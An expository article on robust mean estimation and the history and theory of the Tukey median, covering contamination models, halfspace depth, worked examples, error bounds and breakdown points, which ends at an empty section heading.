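# The Tukey median and the origins of estimators that resist data poisoning

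## Estimating an average from data that an attacker can alter

Robust statistics deals with data that is partly wrong. The errors may come from a copying mistake, a faulty instrument, or a person who wants the analysis to give a false result. The simplest problem in the field is to estimate an average from such data. The ordinary average, or sample mean, is a poor tool for this because one bad value can shift it by any amount. For a list of single numbers, an old and good remedy is the median, the middle number once the list is sorted.

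Much of the data that people now analyse has many dimensions. An image or a genetic profile is a point with thousands of coordinates, and a cloud of such points has no obvious middle. In 1975 the American statistician John Tukey proposed a definition of the middle, now called the Tukey median. It is, roughly, a point that lies deep inside the data in every direction, and it keeps most of the median's protection in any number of dimensions. But no known algorithm computes it in reasonable time when the dimension is large. According to Kamath (2025), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, every method known before 2016 either took a time that grew exponentially with the dimension or let the attacker do more damage as the dimension grew. That year, two groups of computer scientists found fast methods that largely avoid both problems.

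### The task and the attacker's powers

Suppose someone draws n points independently from a distribution in d dimensions whose mean is unknown. The task is to estimate the mean from the points, and the error is the straight-line distance between the estimate and the true mean. The usual test case is the standard Gaussian, in which each coordinate independently follows the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Shifting all the points gives the same problem with a different mean. If all the points are genuine, the sample mean has an error of about √(d/n), which approaches zero as n grows, and no other estimator improves on that by more than a constant factor.

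Suppose an attacker controls a fraction ε of the points, called the corruption fraction. The harm depends on what the attacker is allowed to do, and most papers use one of two sets of rules.

Under Huber contamination, the attacker can add points but cannot remove genuine ones. Each point in the dataset comes from the clean distribution P with probability 1−ε and from some other distribution Q with probability ε, so the data follow the mixture (1−ε)P + εQ. The attacker knows P and the estimator and may choose any Q, but must choose it before seeing the sample.

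Strong contamination removes both restrictions. The University of Washington's *Lecture 2* (2025) describes an attacker who inspects all n genuine points, changes any εn of them to any values, and returns the n points in any order. The remaining genuine points are no longer a fair sample, because the attacker chose which ones to keep. An estimator that copes with strong contamination also copes with Huber contamination, apart from small random variation in the number of bad points. The Washington notes treat seeing the sample in advance as making essentially no difference to most results in the field, but Kamath lists the exact effect of the attacker's different powers as an open research question.

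Real errors are rarely as harmful as those the worst attacker would choose. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* argues for planning around that attacker because a guarantee against arbitrary corruption also covers every milder kind, including kinds nobody thought of. The examples below assume that a tenth of the data is corrupted, which is plausible. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, collected reports of gross errors in ordinary data, including a spot check in a clinic that found 8–12%, and concluded that 5–10% wrong values were typical.

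### The mean and the median in one dimension

Changing one of n values by an amount t changes the sample mean by t/n, so an attacker who can choose any t can move the mean to any value. For example, if 1,000 measurements all lie between 0 and 10, replacing one of them with a billion raises the mean to about a million.

The median of the same data hardly moves. It depends only on the order of the values, so a billion counts as one value above the middle, just as 11 would. To shift the median, the attacker has to change how many values lie on each side of it, and an attacker who controls a fraction ε of the points can move only that fraction from one side to the other.

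Consider a standard Gaussian with true mean 0 and ε = 0.1. Under Huber contamination, the attacker does the most damage by placing all the added points far to the right. Nine tenths of the data are still Gaussian, so the share of the whole dataset below a value b is 0.9 × Φ(b), where Φ(b) is the share of a standard Gaussian below b. The median is the value of b at which this share is one half, so Φ(b) = 0.5/0.9 = 0.556. The median has therefore moved from 0 to the 0.556 quantile of the clean data, which is 0.14.

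An attacker who can replace points does more harm, because deleting values on the left and adding values on the right both push the median to the right. If the attacker moves the lowest tenth of the sample far to the right, the share of the data below b becomes Φ(b) − 0.1, which reaches one half when Φ(b) = 0.6. The median therefore moves to the 0.6 quantile, an error of 0.25.

*Robust statistics* (Loh, 2023) gives the worst-case median for added points as the 1/(2(1−ε)) quantile of the clean distribution. If the attacker replaces points instead, it is the 1/2 + ε quantile. The errors below are in standard deviations and assume enough data that sampling error is negligible.

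| Corruption fraction ε | Attacker adds points | Attacker replaces points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 0.4 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| 0.49 | 2.06 | 2.33 |

For small ε, the error is close to 1.25ε when the attacker adds points and 2.5ε when the attacker replaces them. A finite sample adds an error of order 1/√n, which is about 0.04 at 1,000 points.

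In exchange for this protection, the median is less precise than the mean on clean Gaussian data. Its efficiency there is only 2/π, or 64%, so it needs about 57% more data than the mean to reach the same precision. Martin and Zamar (1993), in *Efficiency-Constrained Bias-Robust Estimation of Location*, consider this efficiency too low for some applications.

### Why some error is unavoidable

When a tenth of the data is bad, no estimator can remove the error of 0.14, even with unlimited computing power.

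A Huber attacker who contaminates 10% of the data can make two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means −0.14 and +0.14 yield data with exactly the same distribution. If both curves are drawn together, the area under the higher curve at each point is about 1.11, so each Gaussian, with its area of 1, fills 90% of it. Rescaling this upper outline to an area of 1 gives a distribution that is 90% left-hand Gaussian plus 10% something else, and also 90% right-hand Gaussian plus 10% something else. The attacker can produce this distribution from either Gaussian, so any estimator's answers have the same distribution in both cases, however large the sample. The two true means are 0.28 apart, so in at least one of the cases the estimator cannot reliably come closer than 0.14.

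If the attacker can replace points, the same trick works with centres at −0.25 and +0.25. The attacker can turn either Gaussian into the average of the two curves by replacing only a tenth of the data. So no estimator has smaller worst-case errors than the median's 0.14 and 0.25.

Both constructions rely on the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* proves that no amount of data reliably separates two distributions if this distance is at most ε/(1−ε) when the attacker adds points, or at most 2ε when the attacker replaces them. For two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 whose means are a small distance δ apart, the total variation distance is about 0.4δ. Means that differ by some multiple of ε are therefore indistinguishable, so no estimator can guarantee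 an error below order ε. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, note that this limit holds in every dimension, even against the weaker Huber attacker. The limit does not fall as n grows, which is the sharpest difference from ordinary statistics. ε must stay below one half because both thresholds reach 1 there, the largest value the distance can take, and any two distributions become indistinguishable.

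The unavoidable error is as low as order ε only because the clean data are known to be Gaussian, or close to it. Suppose we know only that their standard deviation is at most 1, and nine tenths of the sample are zeros and one tenth are 3.16. The whole sample could be clean, with a mean of 0.316, or the clean data could all be zero and an attacker could have added the rest. The Washington notes use these two possibilities to show that the unavoidable error is then of order √ε, which is far larger than ε when ε is small. With no limit on the spread, the far value could be anywhere and the error would have no bound, so any guarantee requires some assumption about the clean data.

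Using the median to estimate the mean also relies on symmetry. In a skewed distribution, such as one of incomes, the two differ even without an attacker. Chen (1998), in *A note on bias robustness of the median*, proved that if the clean distribution is symmetric with a single peak, the median has the smallest worst-case bias under many ways of measuring contamination, and that this can fail without the symmetry.

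### Tukey, Huber and Hampel

Stigler (2010) reports wide agreement that Tukey and Peter Huber were the main creators of robust statistics as a field. Reviews of the subject still routinely start from Tukey's 1960 study of sampling from contaminated distributions. The study's best-known example concerns the spread of data rather than their centre. Two measures of spread are the standard deviation and the mean deviation, which is the average distance of the values from their middle. The astronomer Arthur Eddington had favoured the mean deviation in practice. The statistician Ronald Fisher answered in 1920 that it is only 88% efficient for exactly Gaussian data, so the standard deviation gets the same precision from 88 observations as the mean deviation gets from 100.

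To see what happens when data are very slightly off, Tukey mixed the Gaussian with a small fraction of values from a second Gaussian that had the same centre and three times the spread. He found that the mean deviation became more efficient than the standard deviation at a contamination of 0.008, or eight values in a thousand. Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference*, put the break-even point at 0.00175, or fewer than two values in a thousand, in line with an earlier correction by Huber. The variances they list imply that the mean deviation is about 35% more efficient at Tukey's 0.008. The standard deviation loses its advantage because it is computed from squared distances, so its precision depends on fourth powers, and a value from the wider Gaussian counts 81 times as much on average.

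Tukey's point was that no one would notice such contamination by looking at the data. Huber (2002) recalls in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* that others had seen parts of this before him. The astronomer Simon Newcomb, for example, had modelled measurement errors with mixtures of Gaussians in 1886. Huber credits Tukey with recognising the general problem, that standard methods can be extremely sensitive to departures from their assumptions that are too small to detect.

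Tukey had considered one fairly mild kind of contamination. In a 1964 paper, Huber let the contaminating distribution be anything, which is now called the Huber contamination model, and looked for estimators with the best worst-case performance. He proved that the median has the smallest maximum bias in large samples among all estimators that shift along with the data. He also found a compromise between the mean and the median for cases where random scatter is the main worry. It penalises small deviations by their square, as the mean does, and large ones in proportion to their size, as the median does, which limits the influence of any single value.

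Frank Hampel added a cruder measure, the breakdown point, in his 1968 doctoral thesis. It is the smallest fraction of the data that an attacker must corrupt to make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. Huber compared it to the load at which a bridge collapses. Donoho and Huber later popularised a version for finite samples, which Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, call simple and intuitive. It is the fraction of the n points that the attacker has to change. For the mean, changing one point is enough, so the breakdown point is 1/n, which shrinks to zero as the sample grows. For the median it is about half, and no estimator that shifts along with the data can do better.

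An estimator can become unusable well before it breaks down. At ε = 0.49 the median has not broken down, but it may be off by more than two standard deviations. The breakdown point measures only whether the error is finite, not how large it is. Huber himself came to think that people made too much of it. In 2002 he called insisting uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% just as foolish as uncritically using a method whose breakdown point is below 5%.

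### An example in 10,000 dimensions

In many dimensions, the size of the error becomes the main issue. Suppose the clean data are standard Gaussian with mean 0 in d = 10,000 dimensions, and an attacker adds points at (1, 1, ..., 1) until they make up a tenth of the final sample. Ignoring random scatter, the sample mean is 0.1 in every coordinate. These errors add up across the coordinates, putting the sample mean at a distance of √(10,000 × 0.1²) = 10 from the true mean. The unavoidable error when a tenth of the sample is corrupted is still only a fraction of 1.

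Distance from the true mean does not distinguish the attacker's points from clean ones. The attacker's points lie at a distance of √10,000 = 100 from the true mean of 0, and the clean points lie about as far away. The squared distance of a clean point from 0 is the sum of 10,000 squared Gaussian values, each equal to 1 on average, so it is about 10,000 and the distance is about 100. Nearly every clean point falls between 98 and 102. A cutoff strict enough to remove the attacker's points would therefore also remove a large part of the clean data. Checking one coordinate at a time does not help either, since a value of 1 is one standard deviation from the centre and almost a third of clean values lie further out.

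An attacker can scatter the bad points so that they can't be spotted as duplicates. If each bad point is 0.7 in every coordinate plus independent Gaussian scatter with a standard deviation of about 0.7, the points all differ, but they still lie about 100 from the true mean and move the sample mean by 7. Diakonikolas and Kane state the general rule that outliers at distance √d, all in the same direction, shift the mean by ε√d, so the damage grows with the dimension even though no single point's distance looks unusual.

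This is a simple model of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants altered examples in a machine-learning system's training data to change what the system learns. Together, the planted examples can shift the averages that training relies on in a direction the attacker chooses, even if each one looks ordinary.

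## From Tukey's planar depth to a median in any dimension

In the 10,000-dimensional example above, projecting every point onto the diagonal through (0, ..., 0) and (1, ..., 1) separates the attacker's identical points from the clean ones, which distance from the centre can't do. Nearly all the clean points land within 3 units of 0, while the attacker's land at 100. Nobody knows this direction in advance, so an estimator has to account for every direction. The Tukey median does this, although the paper usually credited with it was mainly about drawing graphs.

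### Tukey's loops and polygons

Tukey (1975), in *Mathematics and the Picturing of Data*, addressed the 1974 International Congress of Mathematicians in Vancouver on how to look at data. Part of the paper deals with summarizing a long list of numbers with a few. Tukey defined a value's depth as its position in the sorted list, counting from the nearer end. The smallest and largest values have depth 1, their neighbours have depth 2, and in a list of 11 the median has depth 6. A summary could then consist of the median and a few pairs of values at matching depths.

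In the seventh of the paper's eight sections, Tukey turned to the plane, where direct generalisations of sorted values "fail miserably" because points in a plane have no natural order. Tukey instead treated a sorted value as a boundary. On a line, the third smallest value is where a marker moving in from the left reaches its third point. In the plane, the marker becomes a straight line that slides across the data in a fixed direction and stops at the i-th point. Tukey called this a line of depth i. Each direction has exactly one such line, and turning the direction through a full circle gives a family of lines that Tukey named the i-loop.

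Finitely many of these lines pass through two data points, and they form the sides of a polygon. Tukey drew two such polygons for a set of 11 points. The "1½-polygon" is the outline of the convex hull, the shape of a rubber band stretched around the data, because its sides leave no points outside. Each side of the "2½-polygon" leaves one point outside. Tukey wanted something in between to match a pair of values at depth 2, but found the 2-loop too complex. Instead, he extended the sides of the inner polygon until they met the outer one, and used the midpoints of the resulting segments to define a "2-polygon".

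Tukey did not assign a depth to an arbitrary point of the plane, single out a deepest point, or extend the construction to three dimensions. He also did not discuss corrupted data in the passage.

### Who supplied the rest

The depth of a point in the plane can be defined using all the half-planes whose edges pass through it. If each of them contains at least i data points, counting those on the edge, then no line of depth i has to move past the point before it stops, whatever its direction. The smallest number of data points in any of these half-planes is therefore a natural measure of the point's depth. David Donoho gave a definition of this kind, for any distribution in any number of dimensions, in a 1982 report at Harvard. Nagy, Schütt and Werner (2018), in *Data depth and floating body*, identify it as the first formal definition. Donoho and Gasko (1992) then studied the deepest point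 as an estimator and calculated its breakdown point in *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness*.

Joseph Hodges had used the same count twenty years before Tukey's paper, to test whether a distribution in the plane is centred on a given point. If it is, every line through that point should split the sample roughly in half. Hodges's test takes the most uneven split and rejects the proposed centre if the smaller side has too few points. As Nagy and colleagues observe, the test statistic is the depth of the proposed centre.

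Hodges only partly worked out how uneven a split to expect from chance alone. Klotz (1959), in *Null Distribution of the Hodges Bivariate Sign Test*, completed the calculation and tabulated the full results for samples of up to 30. Joffe and Klotz (1962), in *Null Distribution and Bahadur Efficiency of the Hodges Bivariate Sign Test*, found that for Gaussian data the test has an efficiency of 2/π relative to the standard test, or about 64%, as for the median in the previous section. The corresponding test on a line has the same efficiency, so the test loses no efficiency by this measure when extended to the plane.

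Later papers tend to give Tukey more credit than his 1975 paper supports. Chen and Tyler (2002), in *The Influence Function and Maximum Bias of Tukey's Median*, define depth as a minimum over one-dimensional projections and attribute that definition to the 1975 paper, which does not contain it. Diakonikolas and Kane also cite the wrong volume of the congress proceedings for Tukey's paper, giving volume 6 instead of volume 2. Tukey did supply the word "depth" and the idea of counting in from every side, so it is reasonable to use his name.

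Parts of the idea are much older. Mizera (2002), in *On Depth and Deep Points*, traces the one-dimensional version to Harold Hotelling in 1929 and sees the beginnings of the multivariate version in Hodges's test. Nagy and colleagues go back to 1822, when the French mathematician Charles Dupin studied "floating bodies". In its modern form, a floating body is what remains of a solid after cutting away every slice of a fixed volume. For data spread evenly over the solid, it is the set of points above a certain depth. Geometers and statisticians studied the same object for decades, largely unaware of each other's work.

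### Depth and the deepest point

A halfspace is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and a closed halfspace includes the boundary itself. The Tukey depth of a point x is the smallest fraction of the data in any closed halfspace that contains x. Only halfspaces with x on the boundary matter, since pushing the boundary inwards until it reaches x can only lose data points. For data x₁, ..., xₙ in d dimensions, this gives

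depth(x) = minimum over all directions u of (1/n) × (the number of i with u·xᵢ ≥ u·x),

where u·x is the position of x along the direction u. In other words, project the data onto a line, count how many points lie at or beyond x, and repeat for every direction. The lowest count, divided by n, is the depth. A point outside the convex hull has depth 0, because some halfspace contains it and no data.

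Mizera gives an equivalent definition that is closer to the problem of corrupted data. The depth of x is the smallest fraction of the data whose removal leaves x outside the convex hull of the rest. If we remove all the points in the closed halfspace through x that contains the fewest data points, the others lie strictly on the far side of its boundary, so their hull cannot contain x. Conversely, if removing some points leaves x outside the hull of the rest, some hyperplane through x has all the remaining points strictly on one side. The closed halfspace on the other side contains only removed points, so the fraction removed is at least the depth.

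The Tukey median is a point of greatest depth. It need not be one of the data points.

### Seven points worked by hand

Take the origin and six points around it: (2, 0), (1, 2), (−1, 2), (−2, 0), (−1, −2) and (1, −2).

The outer points form three pairs on opposite sides of the origin. A line through the origin either separates the two members of a pair or passes through both, so every closed half-plane bounded by such a line contains at least one member of each pair. It also contains the origin, which makes at least four of the seven points. The half-plane x + y ≥ 0 contains exactly four, so the origin has depth 4/7.

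Next take (1, 0), which is not a data point. It has data points directly above and below it, at (1, 2) and (1, −2), and to its right and left, at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Any half-plane with its edge through (1, 0) contains at least one point from each of these pairs, and the half-plane 2x + y ≥ 2 contains only two data points in total, so the depth is 2/7. Checking only half-planes with horizontal or vertical edges would give 3/7, because the lowest count among them is three, for x ≥ 1.

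| Point | An emptiest half-plane | Data points in it | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | x + y ≥ 0 | (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 2), (−1, 2) | 4/7 |
| (1, 0) | 2x + y ≥ 2 | (2, 0), (1, 2) | 2/7 |
| (1, 2) | x + y ≥ 3 | (1, 2) | 1/7 |

The origin is the only Tukey median. Any other point lies on a line that has the origin and at least three outer points strictly on one side, which leaves at most three points for the other side.

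If an attacker moves (2, 0) to (200, 0), the mean jumps from the origin to about (28.3, 0), where its depth is only 1/7 because the half-plane to its right contains only the moved point. The median stays at the origin because the moved point is still directly opposite (−2, 0). Moving the point elsewhere might shift the median, but never outside the convex hull of the six untouched points. Moving one point changes the count in any half-plane by at most one, so the origin still has a depth of at least 3/7, while any location outside that hull has a depth of at most 1/7.

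Nagy and colleagues show the same effect in real measurements of 47 stars in a cluster in the constellation Cygnus, plotted by temperature and light intensity. Most of the stars form one compact group, but four giants lie apart from it. The giants pull the mean towards them, while the deepest point stays inside the main group. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2016), in *Computation of Robust Statistics*, describe the bagplot, a graph based on the same idea. It shows the Tukey median and a surrounding "bag" that holds half the data, and marks as outliers any points that would lie outside the bag if it were enlarged threefold. Tukey had a similar use in mind for depth.

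### Basic properties

In one dimension, the Tukey median is the ordinary median. A line has only two directions, so the depth of x is the share of the data at or below x or the share at or above it, whichever is smaller. Both shares are at least one half at a median, and one of them is less than one half anywhere else.

The Tukey median is also affine equivariant, meaning it does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose we apply any invertible linear map to the coordinates, such as a rotation or a switch from centimetres to inches on one axis, and then shift the origin. Each closed halfspace becomes another closed halfspace containing the same data points, so all depths stay the same and the deepest point is the old one in new coordinates. Some simpler medians lack this property. For example, taking the median of each coordinate separately can give a different point when the axes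 are rotated.

For any level t, the points of depth at least t form a convex set, meaning that the segment between any two of them stays in the set. If x and y both have depth at least t and z lies between them, any closed halfspace containing z also contains x or y, because if both lay strictly outside it, so would z. The halfspace therefore holds at least a fraction t of the data, so z also has depth at least t. These sets are nested and shrink as t rises. Because they are convex, depth can reach its maximum over a whole region but cannot have two separate peaks.

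Often more than one point has the greatest depth. With an even number of values on a line, every point between the middle two is a median. A more extreme case is a dataset made up of the three corners of a triangle, where every point of the triangle has depth 1/3. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *When does the Tukey Median work?*, use "Tukey median" for the whole set of deepest points. Donoho and Gasko suggested averaging over the set, and *Improved performance guarantees for Tukey's median* (2024) likewise takes its centre of mass. This gives a single point and is still affine equivariant.

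### The centre point theorem

For any data set, the deepest point has a depth of at least 1/2 in one dimension and at least 1/(d+1) in d dimensions. A point with a depth of at least 1/(d+1) is called a centre point, so every Tukey median is a centre point, although a centre point need not be a Tukey median.

The proof uses Helly's theorem, which applies to any finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions. If every d+1 of the sets have a point in common, then all of them do.

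A subset of the n data points is called large if it contains more than dn/(d+1) of them. A large subset leaves out fewer than n/(d+1) points. Any d+1 large subsets therefore leave out fewer than n points between them, so at least one data point belongs to all d+1 subsets and hence to their convex hulls. Helly's theorem then implies that some point p lies in the convex hull of every large subset.

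This p is a centre point. Otherwise, some closed halfspace containing p would hold fewer than n/(d+1) data points. The remaining points would form a large subset strictly on the other side of the boundary. Their convex hull would lie there too and could not contain p, which contradicts the choice of p.

For arbitrary data, no guarantee better than a depth of 1/(d+1) is possible. Suppose there is one data point at each corner of a simplex, the shape with d+1 corners that generalises the triangle and the tetrahedron. For any point inside the simplex, a hyperplane through it parallel to one face separates the opposite corner from the other corners. The halfspace on that corner's side contains only one of the d+1 data points, so the depth is 1/(d+1). Points on the surface are no deeper. The same limit holds for large datasets if each corner is replaced with a tight cluster of equal size. In 10,000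 dimensions, the guaranteed depth is about one in ten thousand, which is almost no protection.

Few datasets look like the corners of a simplex, and Nagy and colleagues collect much better bounds for data that are more evenly spread. If a distribution is uniform over a convex solid, the greatest depth is at least (d/(d+1))^d, which is 4/9 in the plane and stays above 1/e, or about 0.37, in every dimension. A solid simplex is the worst case. The lower bound of 1/e also holds for all log-concave distributions, a large class that includes the Gaussian.

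If a distribution looks the same after reflection through a centre, that centre has depth at least 1/2. Reflection swaps the two closed halfspaces on either side of any boundary through the centre, so both have the same probability. Together they cover the whole space, so each has probability at least 1/2. If no flat boundary carries any probability, the probabilities of the two halfspaces add up to exactly 1, so no point can have depth greater than 1/2. The depth of 4/7 in the seven-point example exceeds 1/2 only because the origin was itself a data point and counted on both sides.

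The argument also works under halfspace symmetry, a weaker condition than reflection symmetry. It requires only that every closed halfspace with its boundary through the centre contain at least half the distribution. Moving (2, 0) to (200, 0) broke the reflection symmetry of the seven points but preserved their halfspace symmetry, so the median did not move.

For a standard Gaussian in any number of dimensions, a point at distance r from the centre has depth Φ(−r), which is 0.5 at the centre, 0.16 at distance 1 and 0.023 at distance 2. The data projected onto any direction follow a standard normal distribution, so a boundary at distance s from the centre has probability Φ(−s) on its far side. Among the boundaries through the point, the one perpendicular to the line from the centre is farthest away, at distance r, and so has the least probability on its far side.

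In the 10,000-dimensional example, the attacker's points moved the sample mean a distance of 10 from the true mean. With unlimited data, the halfspace beyond the sample mean along the diagonal contains the attacker's tenth of the data and almost nothing else, so the depth there is at most about 0.1. Every halfspace with its boundary through the true mean contains half of the clean nine tenths, so the true mean has a depth of at least 0.45. The Tukey median is at least as deep as the true mean, so it cannot be anywhere near the sample mean.

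As a sample grows, its depths approach those of the distribution. Donoho and Gasko proved that this convergence is uniform over all locations, for any distribution. In high dimensions, however, even a large sample can be far too small. For example, 10,001 Gaussian points in 10,000 dimensions form a simplex, and every location inside it has the same depth. The usual tie-breaking rule takes the centre of mass of the tied locations, which for a simplex is the average of its corners. The Tukey median then equals the sample mean, and one bad value can move it anywhere.

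## How much corruption the Tukey median withstands

The Tukey median of Gaussian data stays close to the true mean even if an attacker replaces a tenth of the sample, provided there are many more data points than dimensions. The proof consists of counting points in halfspaces.

### The proof for Gaussian data

Suppose the clean data are n points from a Gaussian with unknown mean μ and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. An attacker looks at all the points and replaces εn of them. The University of Washington's *Robust mean estimation in high dimensions* (2025) shows that a point far from μ is shallower than μ in the corrupted data, so it cannot be the Tukey median.

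The proof needs a bound on sampling error that holds for all halfspaces at once, because the attacker chooses the corruption after seeing the data. For a single halfspace, the share of n sampled points that fall inside it typically differs from its true probability by no more than about 1/√n. There are infinitely many halfspaces, but they can divide n points in only about n^d different ways, far fewer than the 2ⁿ possible subsets when n is much larger than d. The largest discrepancy over all halfspaces, denoted s, is therefore of order √(d/n). Statisticians call this uniform convergence.

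1. Every halfspace with its boundary through μ has probability 1/2, so it holds at least 1/2 − s of the clean sample. The attacker can remove at most ε of the sample from it. The depth of μ in the corrupted data is therefore at least 1/2 − s − ε.
2. The Tukey median is the deepest point, so its depth is at least as large.
3. Take any point at distance r from μ. The halfspace that starts there and faces directly away from μ has probability Φ(−r), so it holds at most Φ(−r) + s of the clean sample. The attacker can add at most ε. The depth of the point is therefore at most Φ(−r) + s + ε.

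If the Tukey median lies at distance r from μ, then Φ(−r) + s + ε ≥ 1/2 − s − ε. Rearranging gives Φ(−r) ≥ 1/2 − 2ε − 2s, or

r ≤ Φ⁻¹(1/2 + 2ε + 2s),

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the value with a share q of the standard Gaussian below it. When ε and s are small, the right-hand side is about 5(ε + s), so the error is at most of order ε + √(d/n). The Washington notes state the bound with 3ε, but their own steps give 2ε, as does the proof by Zhu and colleagues.

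The dimension d appears only in the sampling term, which shrinks as n grows. The attacker's contribution does not depend on d because replacing εn points changes the share of points in any halfspace by at most ε.

Reducing the sampling term to the size of ε takes on the order of d/ε² points, which for 10,000 dimensions and ε = 0.1 is a million times some constant. The proven constants are large. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) bounds s by roughly 140 × √(d/n), plus a smaller term, which gives no finite error bound until there are more than 300,000 points per dimension. A constant this large probably comes more from the general-purpose inequality used in the proof than from the behaviour of the Tukey median.

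### The size of the error

With unlimited data, s goes to zero and the bound becomes Φ⁻¹(1/2 + 2ε), which is 0.25 at ε = 0.05 and 0.52 at ε = 0.1.

An attacker who can only add points does less harm. The clean data then make up a fraction 1 − ε of the sample, so μ has a depth of at least (1−ε)/2, and a point at distance r has a depth of at most (1−ε)Φ(−r) + ε. Comparing the two as before gives r ≤ Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε/(1−ε)), which is 0.28 at ε = 0.1. Chen and Tyler proved that this is the exact worst-case error in two or more dimensions.

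The table compares these values with the unavoidable errors from the one-dimensional problem, which no estimator can beat in any dimension. All figures are in standard deviations and assume unlimited data.

| ε | Adding: unavoidable | Adding: Tukey median | Replacing: unavoidable | Replacing: bound for Tukey median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
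| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 1.28 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 1.47 | 0.84 | none |

To cause the error of 0.28, the attacker puts all the added points at a single location slightly less than 0.28 from μ. Every closed halfspace containing that location also contains the attacker's whole tenth of the data, which raises the depth there to just over 0.45. Any other location has a boundary through it with the attacker's points on one side and at most about half of the clean data on the other, so its depth is at most 0.45. The Tukey median is therefore at the attacker's location. On a line, the boundary is a single point and cannot tilt to avoid the attacker's points, so the ordinary median's error is only 0.14.

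Moving the added points further out weakens the attack. Chen and Tyler show that once the points are more than 0.28 from μ, the Tukey median falls back to half that distance from μ, 0.14, and stays there however far out they go. The most harmful points therefore sit well inside the clean data. In the earlier 10,000-dimensional example, the attacker's points moved the sample mean by 10, but with unlimited data they would move the Tukey median by only 0.14.

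Few estimators have a worst-case error that does not grow with the dimension d. Chen and Tyler explain why with a rough argument about influence, which is the shift in an estimate per unit of contamination at one location when the amount of contamination is very small. If an estimator's error on large clean Gaussian samples is approximately Gaussian, its squared influence, averaged over the clean distribution, equals the sample size times its total variance. This average is at least d, the value for the sample mean, so the influence must be at least √d at some location, or 100 in 10,000 dimensions. The Tukey median's influence is at most 1.25 at any location, in any dimension. The argument does not apply to it because its error does not become Gaussian, even in large samples.

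### Why no estimator does much better

Statisticians call an estimator minimax optimal if no other has a smaller worst-case error, often ignoring constant factors. Chen and colleagues proved that the Tukey median is optimal in this sense under Huber contamination. With high probability, its squared error is at most a constant times the larger of d/n and ε². They prove this for ε below 1/5 and note that the argument works up to any fixed level below 1/3. They also show that every estimator has a squared error of at least a smaller constant times the same quantity for some true mean and some contamination.

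The lower bound combines the two limits described earlier, sampling error of order √(d/n) and unavoidable error of order ε from corruption. The Tukey median matches both. Kamath gives the corresponding result for strong contamination with ε below 1/4.

Only the larger term matters, so a modest number of bad points barely affects the accuracy. Corruption starts to dominate when ε reaches about √(d/n), or √(dn) bad points. With a million points in 10,000 dimensions, that is about 100,000 bad points. Taking the median of each coordinate separately keeps its clean-data accuracy only up to about √n bad points, or 1,000 here.

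The constant factors are small when sampling error is negligible. If the attacker adds points, the worst error of the Tukey median is 2.02 times the lower bound for any estimator at ε = 0.1 and 2.59 times at ε = 0.3. Chen and Tyler note that this lower bound may not be attainable, in which case the Tukey median is even closer to the best possible.

### Breakdown at a third or a quarter

The same comparison of depths gives the breakdown point, the smallest corruption fraction at which the error can become arbitrarily large. Almost no clean data lie beyond a very distant point, so its depth is at most about ε. If the attacker adds points, the true centre of a symmetric distribution keeps a depth of at least (1−ε)/2. The distant point therefore cannot be the Tukey median as long as ε < (1−ε)/2, which means ε < 1/3.

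When ε exceeds 1/3, the attacker can move the median arbitrarily far by placing all the added points at one distant location. That location has a depth of at least ε, which is now greater than the depth of any other location, at most about (1−ε)/2. The breakdown point is therefore exactly 1/3 in two or more dimensions. Donoho and Gasko found this value for symmetric distributions. It stood out because they also showed that several methods that discard apparent outliers and average the rest break down at 1/(d+1) or earlier. Liu, Luo and Zuo extended the result to halfspace symmetry and to samples in which many points may lie on one flat surface in *The limit of finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median* (2016).

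If the attacker replaces points, the depth of the true centre can drop to 1/2 − ε. A distant point still has a depth of at most about ε, so the true centre is guaranteed to be deeper only while ε < 1/2 − ε, or ε < 1/4. Zhu and colleagues give a three-dimensional example in which replacing a quarter of the points is enough to defeat the median. The clean data lie in equal shares at the corners of a square, (±1, ±1, 0), and the centre of the square has depth 1/2. The attacker moves the quarter at (1, 1, 0) to (−0.5, −0.5, z). The four locations now form a tetrahedron, and every point in it has depth 1/4. Its centre of mass, the usual choice among tied points, is at height z/4, so the attacker can move the estimate arbitrarily far by raising z.

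This makes 1/4 the breakdown point for halfspace-symmetric distributions as a class, in three or more dimensions. The example is far from Gaussian, however. For Gaussian data, the breakdown point is at least 1/4 by the depth comparison, and at most 1/3 because an attacker who can replace points can do at least as much harm as one who adds them. In the plane, the breakdown point is 1/3 under either kind of attack, because the centre point theorem guarantees that the deepest point has depth at least 1/3 whatever the attacker does.

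For arbitrary data, the centre point theorem guarantees only that the Tukey median has depth at least 1/(d+1). If an attacker controls a fraction ε of the data, any point outside the convex hull of the remaining clean data has depth at most ε, since some halfspace contains it and only the attacker's points. The Tukey median therefore stays inside that hull if ε < 1/(d+1). An attacker who controls exactly 1/(d+1) of the data can break it in the worst case. If the clean data are split equally among d corners of a simplex, the attacker can put the last corner very far away. All points of the simplex are then equally deep, so the Tukey median, taken as their centre of mass, moves with the attacker's corner.

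Between these extremes, the breakdown point depends on D, the greatest depth of any point in the clean distribution. Chen and Tyler show that if this distribution is continuous, added points must make up at least a fraction D/(1+D) of the data to break the median. Log-concave distributions have D ≥ 1/e, so the Tukey median withstands at least 26% added points in any dimension, even if the distribution is lopsided. If the attacker replaces points instead, the same reasoning gives D/2, which is at least 18% for log-concave distributions.

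### Estimators that last until one half

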